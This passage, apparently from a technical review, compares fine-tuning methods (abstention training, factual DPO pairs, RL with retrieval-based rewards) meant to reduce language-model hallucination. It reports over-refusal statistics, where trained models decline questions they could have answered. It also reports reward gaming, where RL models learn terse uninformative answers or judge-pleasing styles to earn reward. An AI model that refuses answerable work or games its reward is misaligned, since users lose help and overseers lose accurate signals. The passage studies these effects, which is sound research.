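| DBpedia | 52.0 / 26.0 | 47.0 / 26.2 | 49.0 / 17.5 | 31.5 / 5.2 |
| IMDb (films) | 44.8 / 21.0 | 40.7 / 23.2 | 43.0 / 16.0 | 32.5 / 4.2 |
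| SimpleQA | 20.0 / 35.9 | 16.8 / 35.2 | 17.3 / 26.8 | 4.9 / 2.1 |
| CRAG (mixed questions) | 58.7 / 25.7 | 57.5 / 20.2 | 57.0 / 23.4 | 39.4 / 4.4 |

Without the instruction, fine-tuning moderately reduced wrong answers and lost few right ones. On SimpleQA, for instance, wrong answers fell by 9.1 points and right answers by 2.7. On CRAG, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. With the instruction, the error rate fell to about 5% or less on every test, but the model lost between a quarter and three quarters of its original right answers. The instruction had little effect on the model before fine-tuning, so most of its effect afterward depended on the training.

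The training barely changed scores on two general benchmarks. MMLU went from 82.7% to 82.8%, and the harder MMLU-Pro went from 66.3% to 65.4%. The MMLU-Pro drop is about 108 questions out of 12,032, close to the smallest loss that a paired comparison could distinguish from noise. The general benchmarks did not include code or instructions with checkable requirements, so these results are good evidence about performance on knowledge tests but little evidence about other capabilities.

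One of Meta's control experiments also bears on whether unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess or make it forget. The researchers trained a copy of the model on the same 3,000 questions but always gave it the correct answer. Without the instruction, its right answers on SimpleQA barely changed, from 20.0% to 18.9%, while its wrong answers rose from 35.9% to 78.5% because it almost stopped abstaining. Forgetting can't explain much of that increase, so a single pass over a few thousand answers, many of them unfamiliar, was enough to teach the model to answer whether or not it knew. Kaplan and colleagues would have missed this effect because they only tested questions the model had known.

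### Cutting or marking part of an answer

A model can usually write some parts of a long answer reliably but not others. In one test, the *ConfQA* model declined to write 12.6% of the biographies, although it presumably could have stated some correct facts about many of those people. Leaving out only the doubtful parts, or marking them, would be more useful.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried both. Their method, UNIT, starts from existing human-written answers, splits them into claims and estimates how uncertain the model is about each one. For every token in a claim, the researchers look at the alternatives the model considered and compute

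(probability of alternatives with the same meaning) / (probability of alternatives with the same meaning or a contradictory one)

Suppose the model is reading a city's population and, at one token, gives 60% probability to tokens that agree with the stated figure and 20% to tokens that contradict it. The ratio for that token is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. A claim's uncertainty score is 1 minus the product of its tokens' ratios. UNIT treats the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar. This cutoff is relative, so a quarter of the claims would count as unfamiliar even for a model that knew nearly everything in the data.

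The cutting version rewrites each training answer without these claims. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on up to 14,016 long answers, sometimes adding the 1,022 examples of the LIMA dataset. With all 14,016, 70.5% of the claims in Llama's biographies were correct, compared with 50.2% after training on the original answers. With a tenth of the data, the gain was about 3 points. Qwen gained about 5 points with the full set. The answers also became less informative. A judge model that ignored correctness preferred Llama's answers to those of a reference model 10.0% of the time, down from 15.6%. Wu and colleagues did not count how many correct claims disappeared.

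The marking version keeps the original answers and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure of. The answers stayed about as accurate and informative as after ordinary training, but the lists were poor at identifying errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model marked and the share of true claims that it left unmarked. Marking at random would score 50%, and the trained models mostly scored between 51% and 55%. They predicted their own uncertainty scores better, at 57% to 72%, so much of the problem is that those scores don't predict well which claims are true. Even with the best possible cutoff, using the scores to identify errors would rarely have reached 65%. The study used no general benchmarks.

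In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) remove errors from the model's own drafts, so the training data adds no unfamiliar facts. For a biography, they use a larger model to check each statement against Wikipedia and delete the false ones. In mathematics and code, each step depends on earlier ones, so they keep everything up to the first error and then write "Unsure from here". To control how cautious the model becomes, they draw five drafts for each question and choose a better or worse one to edit. A worse draft leaves less correct material, so the model learns to stop sooner.

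The HALT paper reports tests with LoRA on four open models from 2024 but gives no training set size. Its main result comes from a Llama 3 70B model trained for high caution on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code together. On average, 87% of what the model wrote was correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, its answers contained only 25% of what a complete answer needs, compared with about 47% after ordinary fine-tuning. For every 100 pieces of information that complete answers would contain, HALT produced roughly 4 wrong ones and ordinary fine-tuning roughly 45.

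Another version of HALT marks doubtful steps as uncertain instead of deleting them. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that the unmarked parts were about as accurate as HALT's normal answers, and that the full text was about as complete as after ordinary training. This looks much better than UNIT's marking, probably because HALT trains the model on checked errors. But the two studies used different measures, and HALT marks everything after the first error, so a user would still have to find out which later steps are wrong.

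The evidence that HALT preserves general ability is weak. A judge model compared a moderately cautious HALT model with the base model on 578 prompts, and HALT won 50.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. All the prompts came from the four datasets that HALT was trained on, so the result is weak evidence about other skills. It also depended on the biographies, where HALT won 66%. On the other three datasets combined, HALT won 149 comparisons and lost 188, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. Franzmeyer and colleagues expected some losses there because judges may penalise incomplete answers. They did not run this comparison on the highly cautious model with 87% correctness.

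### How often do the models decline what they knew?

The main objection to training a model to admit ignorance is that it may also decline questions it could have answered. If it declines a third of them, it may be less useful than the original model, even if it rarely makes a mistake.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues also ran the original LLaMA 13B on the questions that the replacement version chose to attempt, so we can estimate directly how many correct answers were lost to refusals. On familiar ParaRel topics, the original model answered 41.5% of all the questions correctly. The replacement version attempted questions that made up 34.5 of those 41.5 points, so it declined about 17% of the questions the original had got right. On new topics, it declined about 40% of them. A model can thus seem well adjusted on its training topics but be far too cautious on others.

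*ConfQA* with its instruction also abstains too often for most purposes. On CRAG, training reduced wrong answers by 15.8 percentage points and right answers by 18.1, compared with the original model under the same instruction. The fine-tuned model still chose when to abstain better than chance. It got 39.4% right and 4.4% wrong, whereas abstaining at random equally often would have left 32% right and 11% wrong. Losing those right answers to avoid the wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.15 times as much harm as a right one does good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 53%. On SimpleQA, where the original model made many more mistakes, the threshold is 26%.

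The model gives most of those right answers again when the user leaves out the instruction. On DBpedia it then got 49.0% right, compared with 52.0% for the original model, so the training mostly changed when the model abstains and erased little knowledge. A single trained model therefore offers two levels of caution. HALT offers three, but each needs a separately trained model. Developers can use these levels to match the model's caution to how serious an error would be, but they don't make the model better at choosing which answers to withhold.

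The choice of training examples can improve or damage that judgment. When Meta used 3,000 MMLU questions instead of simple facts, the model with the instruction abstained on 92.7% of CRAG questions. The researchers suspect that the mixture of tasks in MMLU lowered its confidence generally. Stricter labels also increase over-refusal. An earlier method, IDK, counts a fact as known only if the model answers consistently, and Meta's version required at least four correct answers out of five. With the instruction, the resulting model answered 1.1% of CRAG questions incorrectly but only 20.7% correctly. This rule teaches a model to withhold many of the facts it recalls some of the time, which make up much of what it can usefully answer.

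Answerable examples should help prevent over-refusal, and HypoTermInstruct includes many of them. On test questions about real terms, models trained on it explicitly refused 0.1 to 1.8 points more often than the control models. They also ignored the terms 1.7 to 5.2 points less often, so they gave a useful response slightly more often overall. But real terms such as "publicity" are familiar to any language model, so this test provides little evidence about facts that a model only just remembers, where over-refusal is more likely.

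For long answers, partial abstention is the most convincing remedy. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared HALT, which uses partial abstention, with IDK, which makes a model either answer in full or decline. The table gives Llama 3 70B's scores, which combine correctness with completeness and have a maximum of 1. A complete answer contains everything the original model could get right.

| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
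|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| IDK | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| HALT | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

IDK did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on everything except biographies, because a model that refuses to write a whole program because of one bad line also loses the correct lines. IDK's results in mathematics and code are very uncertain, however. HALT's lead depends on how a complete answer is defined. When answers were scored against everything a full answer should contain, HALT clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning only on biographies, 0.33 to 0.26, and the two were about equal elsewhere.

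Over-refusal also matters less if the system can look up the answer. In Meta's proposed design, the model's "I am unsure" triggers a web search. On CRAG, this design answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 61.1% when the system searched every time, and cut the typical wait from 1.9 seconds to 1.3. The model alone typically answers in 0.5 seconds, so an unnecessary abstention adds about 1.4 seconds. Combining abstention training with retrieval has become common enough that *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) studied R-Tuning as one of two standard methods. When the prompt includes documents, the developer has to label each question by whether the model can answer it with those documents, not just from memory.

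### Does the habit carry over to other kinds of question?

Abstention learned on one set of facts seems to extend to others. The *ConfQA* model was trained only on DBpedia but became more cautious on questions about films and on SimpleQA. In all these cases, an answer exists and the model doesn't know it. Other questions are unanswerable because they assume something false or leave out something important, and some facts may have changed since training.

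*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that cover six kinds of unanswerable question: those with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intentions. In one example, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. An answer that points out the problem or asks for the weight counts as abstention. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and includes answerable ones to detect over-refusal.

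Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Most handled questions with no known answer well but struggled in other situations that called for abstaining, and larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones. The more lasting result comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning made the model abstain more reliably in most situations but much less reliably when context was missing. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few examples of missing context. If the same training can improve abstention in some situations and worsen it in another, abstention is probably several skills, and a developer shouldn't expect examples of one to teach the rest.

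Kirichenko and colleagues did not test models trained with the methods in this section, and the studies of those methods mostly do not address the question. Meta left questions with false premises or changing answers out of its CRAG test, and HypoTermInstruct covers only unfamiliar names. *R-Tuning* is the exception. It includes tests on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats and how long an invented animal, the Leogoteo, lives. LLaMA 13B declined to answer 5% to 28% of these questions before training and 96% to 98% afterwards. But Zhang and colleagues used only unanswerable questions, even though one of the three datasets also has 2,337 answerable ones, so a model that had learned to express doubt about any unusual question would have scored just as well.

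Models may already recognise more of these problems than they admit. *AbstentionBench* found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, although the models often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to say so. A small fine-tune might therefore only have to teach a model to use that distinction in its answers. Fine-tuning should also have to outperform a good prompt, since Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention without training by listing the situations in which a model should abstain.

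Their benchmark could be used to test this properly. For mathematics and science, they copied existing problems and deleted the information needed to solve them, so each unsolvable problem has a solvable twin. A researcher could test a model on these pairs before and after training it on invented terms or on its own mistakes. If the model starts to decline the unsolvable problems and still solves their twins, the habit of admitting ignorance has carried over.

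## Can training on pairs of better and worse answers raise accuracy, and not only caution?

Training on pairs of better and worse answers can produce more right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Abstention training rarely produces more right answers, because it reduces wrong ones mainly by withholding them. A model often gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, and training on pairs can make the right answer the usual one without teaching new facts. The best evidence for this comes from short factual questions. On longer answers such as biographies, results range from large gains to none, and some of the apparent gains come from saying less.

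### What DPO does with a pair

The usual method is DPO, whose loss for one pair is −log σ(βm). The margin m is the logarithm of the factor by which training has increased the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the ratio quadruples, so m is log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the loss falls only to 0.63.

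DPO therefore keeps pushing for a long time. The push on each pair is proportional to σ(−βm), so at β = 0.1 it halves only once the ratio has grown 59,000-fold. This may make a model overconfident. In *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), post-trained models tested on obscure facts made 10 to 35 times as many errors made with at least 95% confidence as their base models did. Limiting the growth of the margin during DPO reduced such errors in Mistral 7B by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO, without lowering its scores on general reasoning tests.

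### Making factual pairs without human labels

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built their pairs automatically:

1. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims.
3. A program scores each claim. In one version, a small fact-checking model looks for support in Wikipedia. In the other, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a model answers it 20 times. The score is the share of answers in the largest group that agree.
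4. For every two answers to a prompt, the one with the higher average score becomes the better answer.

In the version without Wikipedia, a claim's score doesn't depend on whether it matches the model's usual answer. If the model reliably answers "cello" when asked what Yo-Yo Ma plays, a claim that he plays the flute also gets a high score. The score therefore rewards writing about things the model knows more than getting them right.

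The biography training set had ten biographies for each of 296 people, which gives 2,960 texts but up to 13,320 pairs. The medical set had six answers to each of 900 questions, which gives up to 13,500 pairs. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model.

| Model | Biographies, correct / wrong | Medical answers, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
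| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with Wikipedia pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with confidence pairs | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |
| Chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| Chat version, then Wikipedia pairs | 19.9 / 4.1 | 9.4 / 5.3 |
| Chat version, then confidence pairs | 20.9 / 4.8 | 10.3 / 5.7 |

Training on Wikipedia pairs reduced the SFT model's errors in biographies by 61% and increased the number of correct facts by 40%. Developers usually start from a finished model, so the chat version better indicates what a small fine-tune would achieve today. Its biographies also improved, but its medical answers hardly changed. The tests covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions, so small differences are unreliable.

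The improvement doesn't seem to be an artefact of automatic grading. Human checkers rated 58% of the claims in Llama 1's biographies as accurate after SFT and 85% after DPO. However, the answers became plainer and less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. Tian and colleagues did not test the models on mathematics, code or general instructions.

### When factual training and helpfulness pull apart

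Ordinary preference training rewards helpful answers, which tend to be long and detailed. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that this training increases hallucination, while training on factual pairs alone makes a model less helpful. They compared several mixtures on Llama 2 70B. In the table, the win rate is how often a judge model preferred each model's responses to those of the model trained with ordinary DPO.

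| Training | Win rate | Biographies, correct / wrong | Other factual requests, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 |
| SFT, then 18,454 ordinary pairs | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 |
| SFT, then 3,315 factual pairs | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 |
| SFT, then both sets of pairs | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 |

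FLAME treats requests for facts differently from other requests. A model first labels each instruction by whether a good response needs facts, and it labeled 1,013 of the 3,200 SFT instructions this way. For these, SFT uses answers from the pretrained model, since human answers may contain facts it didn't learn in pretraining. DPO then combines ordinary pairs with 4,211 factual ones. FLAME leaves out any factual pair whose answers differ in helpfulness by more than half a point on a 1-to-5 scale.

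The finished model was about as helpful as the model trained with ordinary DPO and made 6.5 fewer errors per biography. It also seemed to match the level of detail to its knowledge. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, it wrote a short biography, whereas the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed one with many errors. When Lin and colleagues nearly doubled the number of factual pairs to 6,340 using the same instructions, FActScore rose only from 44.9% to 45.1%.

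In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt FLAME with the same 70B model but had less success. FLAME's FActScore was 2.6 points higher than ordinary DPO's, compared with 5.6 in the original, and its win rate was only 37.7%. The original reward models were not public and the original judge was no longer available, so the team used substitutes, which may explain part of the gap.

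Amatya and colleagues also applied FLAME to Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from 2024, and found no significant gain in accuracy on biographies, other factual requests or short questions. FactAlign, a related method that labels both whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, did no better on that model. They trained each method only once on Llama 3.1, using LoRA and often less training than the original papers. But on 190 prompts, the FactAlign model released by its developers averaged 32.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 for its starting model, and 12.0 unsupported claims, compared with 14.7. So this kind of training can work, but the result depends on details that are hard to reproduce.

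### Better recall, shorter answers or vaguer ones?

If a model left out claims at random, the number of correct claims and the number of wrong claims would fall by the same percentage. The table compares this with what happened in biographies.

| Experiment | Change in correct claims | Change in wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, SFT model, Wikipedia pairs | +40% | −61% |
| Tian and colleagues, SFT model, confidence pairs | −7% | −60% |
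| Tian and colleagues, chat model, Wikipedia pairs | +5% | −37% |
| Lin and colleagues, factual pairs after SFT | −6% | −11% |
| Lin and colleagues, factual pairs added to ordinary ones | −4% | −13% |
| Amatya and colleagues, FLAME on Llama 3.1 8B | −12% | −17% |

The biographies in the first row contain more correct claims and more claims overall, so leaving claims out can't explain that result. The confidence pairs mostly taught the model which claims to omit, and it chose them well. The result in the last row is close to what random shortening would produce, and the average share of supported claims per biography fell slightly, from 35.1% to 33.8%.

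Shortening answers may also remove more errors than cutting parts of them at random would. *ADAPT* (2026) found that models describing images become much more likely to hallucinate late in an answer. If the same is true of biographies, a model could improve its precision just by stopping sooner.

Vagueness is harder to measure, but the FLAME experiments show a sign of it. On factual requests other than biographies, training on factual pairs alone made responses 23% longer, yet the number of claims fell from 45.7 to 36.5. Responses therefore used about 50% more text per claim, which might be useful explanation or padding. Biographies became 5% shorter and had 9% fewer claims, so their text per claim barely changed.

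Counting correct claims doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an easy or irrelevant claim counts as much as an important one. For the models that wrote full biographies, Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies. Their automatic checker also rejected many claims that were probably true. Where two human annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) proposes measuring whether an answer covers the information its question calls for. For biographies, a tester could write a fixed list of questions about each person and look for the answers in the text. "Born in Vienna", "born in Europe" and no mention of a birthplace would then count as three different results.

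### Short questions as a test of recall

A short question with one right answer leaves a model little room to be vague or to omit facts selectively. In *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained models on such questions with a method called PKUE. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Memory Alignment* (2025), describes the experiments in detail.

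The researchers took 24,000 Chinese questions based on popular entries in an online encyclopedia. The model answered each question eight times with high randomness, then compared its answers with a reference answer. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on up to eight pairs per question, each containing a right answer and a wrong one. Questions it always got right or always got wrong produced no pairs, so training concentrated on facts the model could sometimes recall. The total of up to 192,000 pairs is well beyond the size of a small targeted fine-tune.

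The table gives accuracy in percent, except for AlignBench, where a judge model scores responses out of 10.

| Test | Qwen2-7B, before | Qwen2-7B, after | Baichuan1, before | Baichuan1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions like those in training | 56.3 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 57.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 52.8 | 54.5 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| HalluQA (misleading Chinese questions) | 46.4 | 49.8 | 32.0 | 38.4 |
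| CMMLU (Chinese multiple choice) | 80.9 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| HaluEval (recognising hallucinations) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| AlignBench (general skills) | 6.69 | 6.96 | 5.03 | 5.30 |

The first row is good evidence of better recall. An "I don't know" counts as wrong, so the models could not gain by abstaining, and the test questions came from different encyclopedia entries than the training questions. Qwen answered about 88 more of the 3,462 questions correctly, which is too large a gain to be chance if training changed the results on no more than 20% of the questions. Its gain on TruthfulQA is only 14 questions out of 817 and could be noise.

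These results show no sign of lost capability. AlignBench includes mathematics, reasoning and writing, and both models improved on all three. However, the experiments did not cover programming or long tasks with tools. Both models are old, and the stronger one gained much less on short questions, so current models may have less to gain.

Training on long answers seems to transfer poorly to short questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen, its accuracy on short questions went from 56.3% to 56.2% with Tian and colleagues' method and to 55.2% with FLAME. Baichuan gained 2 to 3 points, but Tian and colleagues' method lowered Baichuan's AlignBench score from 5.03 to 4.29. Zhang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, but the independent experiment with FLAME on Llama 3.1 had similar results. FLAME made that model more cautious but not more accurate, as abstention on SimpleQA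 rose from 81.2% to 85.1% while accuracy went from 3.4% to 3.2%.

Training Baichuan with PKUE on 24,000 questions produced an average gain of 3.9 points across the tests, and training it on all 177,714 produced a gain of 5.0. The gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a few thousand might provide a useful part of it.

Another DPO variant also improved accuracy on a test where abstaining is impossible. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds true-or-false labels to ordinary preference pairs, and includes invented false answers. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. The gain can't come from shorter or vaguer answers, but TruthfulQA is about popular myths, so it may not carry over to recalling obscure facts.

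### Both answers should come from the same source

In text, training a model to prefer answers written by an expert, or by a model with access to documents, over its own can make it produce more wrong claims. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies with the help of Wikipedia passages, and these were clearly more accurate than its unaided ones. But when they used the assisted biographies as the better answers and the unaided ones as the worse, wrong claims rose from 22.0 per biography before training to 34.9. Training on pairs made only from unaided biographies lowered the count from 22.0 to 20.7.

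Lin and colleagues blame unfamiliar facts in the assisted biographies, but PKUE's experiments suggest another cause. When Baichuan was trained with reference answers as the better ones and its own as the worse, its accuracy on short questions fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. When both answers came from the reference data, accuracy was 49.1%, so training on text the model didn't write did not alone cause the drop. DPO can lower its loss by learning any consistent difference between the two answers, including length and style, and the model will learn that difference instead of the facts if it is easier to learn.

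Pairs are much safer when the same outside model writes both answers, though they can still worsen the trained model's general responses. Qwen reached 58.2% on short questions after training on pairs written by Baichuan, almost matching the 58.8% it reached with its own. Tian and colleagues also trained Llama 2 successfully on pairs written by Llama 1. But a judge model preferred the Baichuan-trained Qwen's general responses to the original Qwen's only 39% of the time, compared with 58% when Qwen trained on its own pairs.

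### Small sets of pairs for models that describe images

Some of the smallest successful sets of pairs come from work on models that answer questions about images. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used about 1,400 answers in which people had corrected the mistakes, so the two answers in each pair differ mainly where the error was. This gives a more precise signal than a pair of biographies, where the better one may still contain several false claims that DPO makes more likely. The researchers report that the model achieved leading results on trustworthiness at the time and remained helpful.

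*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) introduced OPA-DPO, which also uses expert corrections but first brings the original and corrected answers closer to what the model would write. Two LLaVA-1.5 models trained this way on 4,800 examples got the best results on more than half of the hallucination tests. Competing methods generally needed over 10,000 examples.

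More recently, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (*FINER*, 2026) used far more data, training four models on up to 160,000 pairs of answers about small details, such as whether a car's bumper is yellow or chrome. Their test pairs each question containing a false detail with a question whose details are all true, and a model must answer both correctly. On questions about relations between several objects, InternVL-3.5-14B improved from 47.0% to 71.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 30.1% to 38.3%. Results on other hallucination tests mostly improved too, with a few losses of about half a point.

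On the same questions about relations, the RLHF-V model scored 1.6% and the OPA-DPO model 2.2%, below the 4% expected from guessing. So success on older hallucination tests may not extend to harder questions. The low scores don't show that the training sets were too small, because both systems also started from much weaker models. Testing the effect of size would require training the same model on 1,400, 4,800 and 160,000 pairs.

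These small numbers probably don't carry over to recalling facts from memory. The image contains the answer, so a correction mostly teaches the model to use the image. A corrected biography may contain a fact the model never learned. The closest equivalent in text is a summary or an answer based on a supplied document, where the errors are intrinsic. *BALTO* (2026) makes correction more precise for such tasks by using a training signal for individual tokens. It was more faithful to the supplied text than the other methods in all six combinations of model and test, and it balanced faithfulness and informativeness better.

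For facts recalled from memory, a developer can choose both the better and the worse answer from the model's own attempts, as PKUE does, so that the error is the main difference between them. As training changes the model, these pairs become less representative of its answers. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by scoring new answers throughout training.

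## Does reinforcement learning reduce hallucination at a lower cost to other skills?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can reduce hallucination much more than SFT or DPO while leaving scores on general tests almost unchanged. Whether it does so depends on the reward. Rewarding only right answers can teach a model to stop abstaining, and rewarding accurate claims can teach it to say very little. RL also takes far more computing than you would expect from the number of training prompts, because the model writes many answers to each prompt and another system has to score them.

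### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen and colleagues score each answer as a whole. Their method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), has four steps:

1. They select prompts about checkable facts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and save up to ten web pages for each. They drop a prompt if they find fewer than three reliable pages.
2. The model in training writes eight answers to the prompt.
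3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares each answer with eight passages from the saved pages.
4. The answer earns 1 if the passages contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise.

An answer doesn't lose reward for leaving out facts or for including claims that the passages don't mention. An answer that invents a detail about an obscure person may therefore earn full reward if no passage contradicts it.

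The argument that this reward spares other skills starts from what RL with a KL penalty tries to maximise:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y to a given prompt, π(y) is the probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now consider the distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the first expression gives

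β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible choice is π = π\*.

Under Binary RAR, r is 1 for every error-free answer, so training multiplies the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor. If the model used to write one error-free answer twice as often as another, it still does. Only the balance between error-free answers and the rest changes. If a share q of the answers was error-free at the start, the new share is

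q · exp(1/β) / (q · exp(1/β) + 1 − q)

With q = 40% and β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.39, and the new share is 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.60), or 83%.

A reward for the share of supported claims doesn't have this property. Suppose two answers contain no errors, but the passages support every claim in the first and only 60% of the claims in the second, because they don't cover the rest. At β = 0.5, training would multiply the odds of the first answer against the second by exp(0.4/0.5), or 2.2. This helps explain why this reward produced vaguer answers, since almost any web page supports a general statement.

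### What the formula doesn't protect

Binary RAR can still make answers shorter, because short answers are error-free more often than long ones. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being right. An answer with 10 claims is then error-free 35% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 4% of the time. If the model originally wrote both lengths equally often, then under the formula with β = 0.5 it would write the short one 72% of the time.

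The formula also covers only the training prompts, so it can't show that the model will still write good code. Chen and colleagues think the model kept its mathematics and coding skills mainly because the factual prompts used in training have little in common with either subject.

Real training also stops far from the optimum. Training worked well with β at 0.003, which makes exp(1/β) a 145-digit number. The optimal model would then almost never make an error on a prompt it could answer without one, but the trained models still made many. With β at 0.001, the model learned to get a high reward by giving brief, uninformative answers. The formula gives nearly the same optimum for both values, so it can't explain why one worked and the other failed. The penalty probably matters because it slows the model's drift during training.

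### Results on Qwen3

The table compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B. The second column gives the percentage of unsupported claims in long answers, averaged over biographies and texts about other real subjects. The third gives the error rate on short questions, averaged over PopQA and GPQA.

| Training | Unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | Average of ten general tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
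| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| RL, judge model's overall rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| RL, share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 62.2 | 53.9 |

SFT and DPO did little harm to general skills but also did little to reduce hallucination. Both used answers chosen by their share of supported claims, because for many prompts all eight answers got the same all-or-nothing score, which left no basis for choosing between them. The fairest comparison with DPO is therefore the RL run that also used the share of supported claims as its reward. That run cut unsupported claims by 21.3 points, compared with 8.5 for DPO, though some of the advantage may come from longer training.

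Turning the share of supported claims into a yes-or-no score, with a cutoff at 50%, did not fix its problems. Having the larger model rate each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 did not fix them either, because the model in training learned which styles of answer got high ratings. So Binary RAR seems to need both the binary score and the check of the whole answer.

On short questions, most of the improvement came from abstention. The percentages below follow from the paper's figures for Qwen3-8B.

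| Test | Before, right / wrong / abstained | After, right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4 / 71.2 / 8.4 | 18.0 / 26.8 / 55.2 |
| GPQA | 48.8 / 50.0 / 1.2 | 44.2 / 28.3 / 27.5 |

The model abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. On PopQA, right answers fell by 2.4 percentage points and wrong answers by 44.4, which is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer matters even a tenth as much as getting a right one. The lost right answers were over-refusals, not forgotten facts. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly higher than before training.

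The formula doesn't predict even this small loss. Right answers and abstentions both earn 1, so their relative odds should stay the same on each question, and both should become more likely as wrong answers become less likely. In practice, a model can't adjust its probabilities for each question separately, so what it learns from questions it can't answer also affects its responses to questions it can.

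The general tests show no large regression. None of the ten scores fell by more than 2.4 points on either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B's average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The biggest changes were on a set of reasoning puzzles, where Qwen3-8B gained 4.0 points and Qwen3-4B lost 2.4. IFEval scores fell on both models, by 2.0 and 1.4 points, which is only about ten and seven prompts. Several of the tests are too small to detect a loss of 2 or 3 points, and the set doesn't include MMLU or long tasks with tools.

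### How much should an abstention earn?

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer. Other RL methods give it less, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one W and an abstention A, the threshold is

(A − W) / (R − W)

| Reward scheme | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
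| Small reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Under Binary RAR, a model optimized only for reward would answer a question only when it was certain. The KL penalty keeps the model answering, which helps explain why the method fails when the penalty is too weak.

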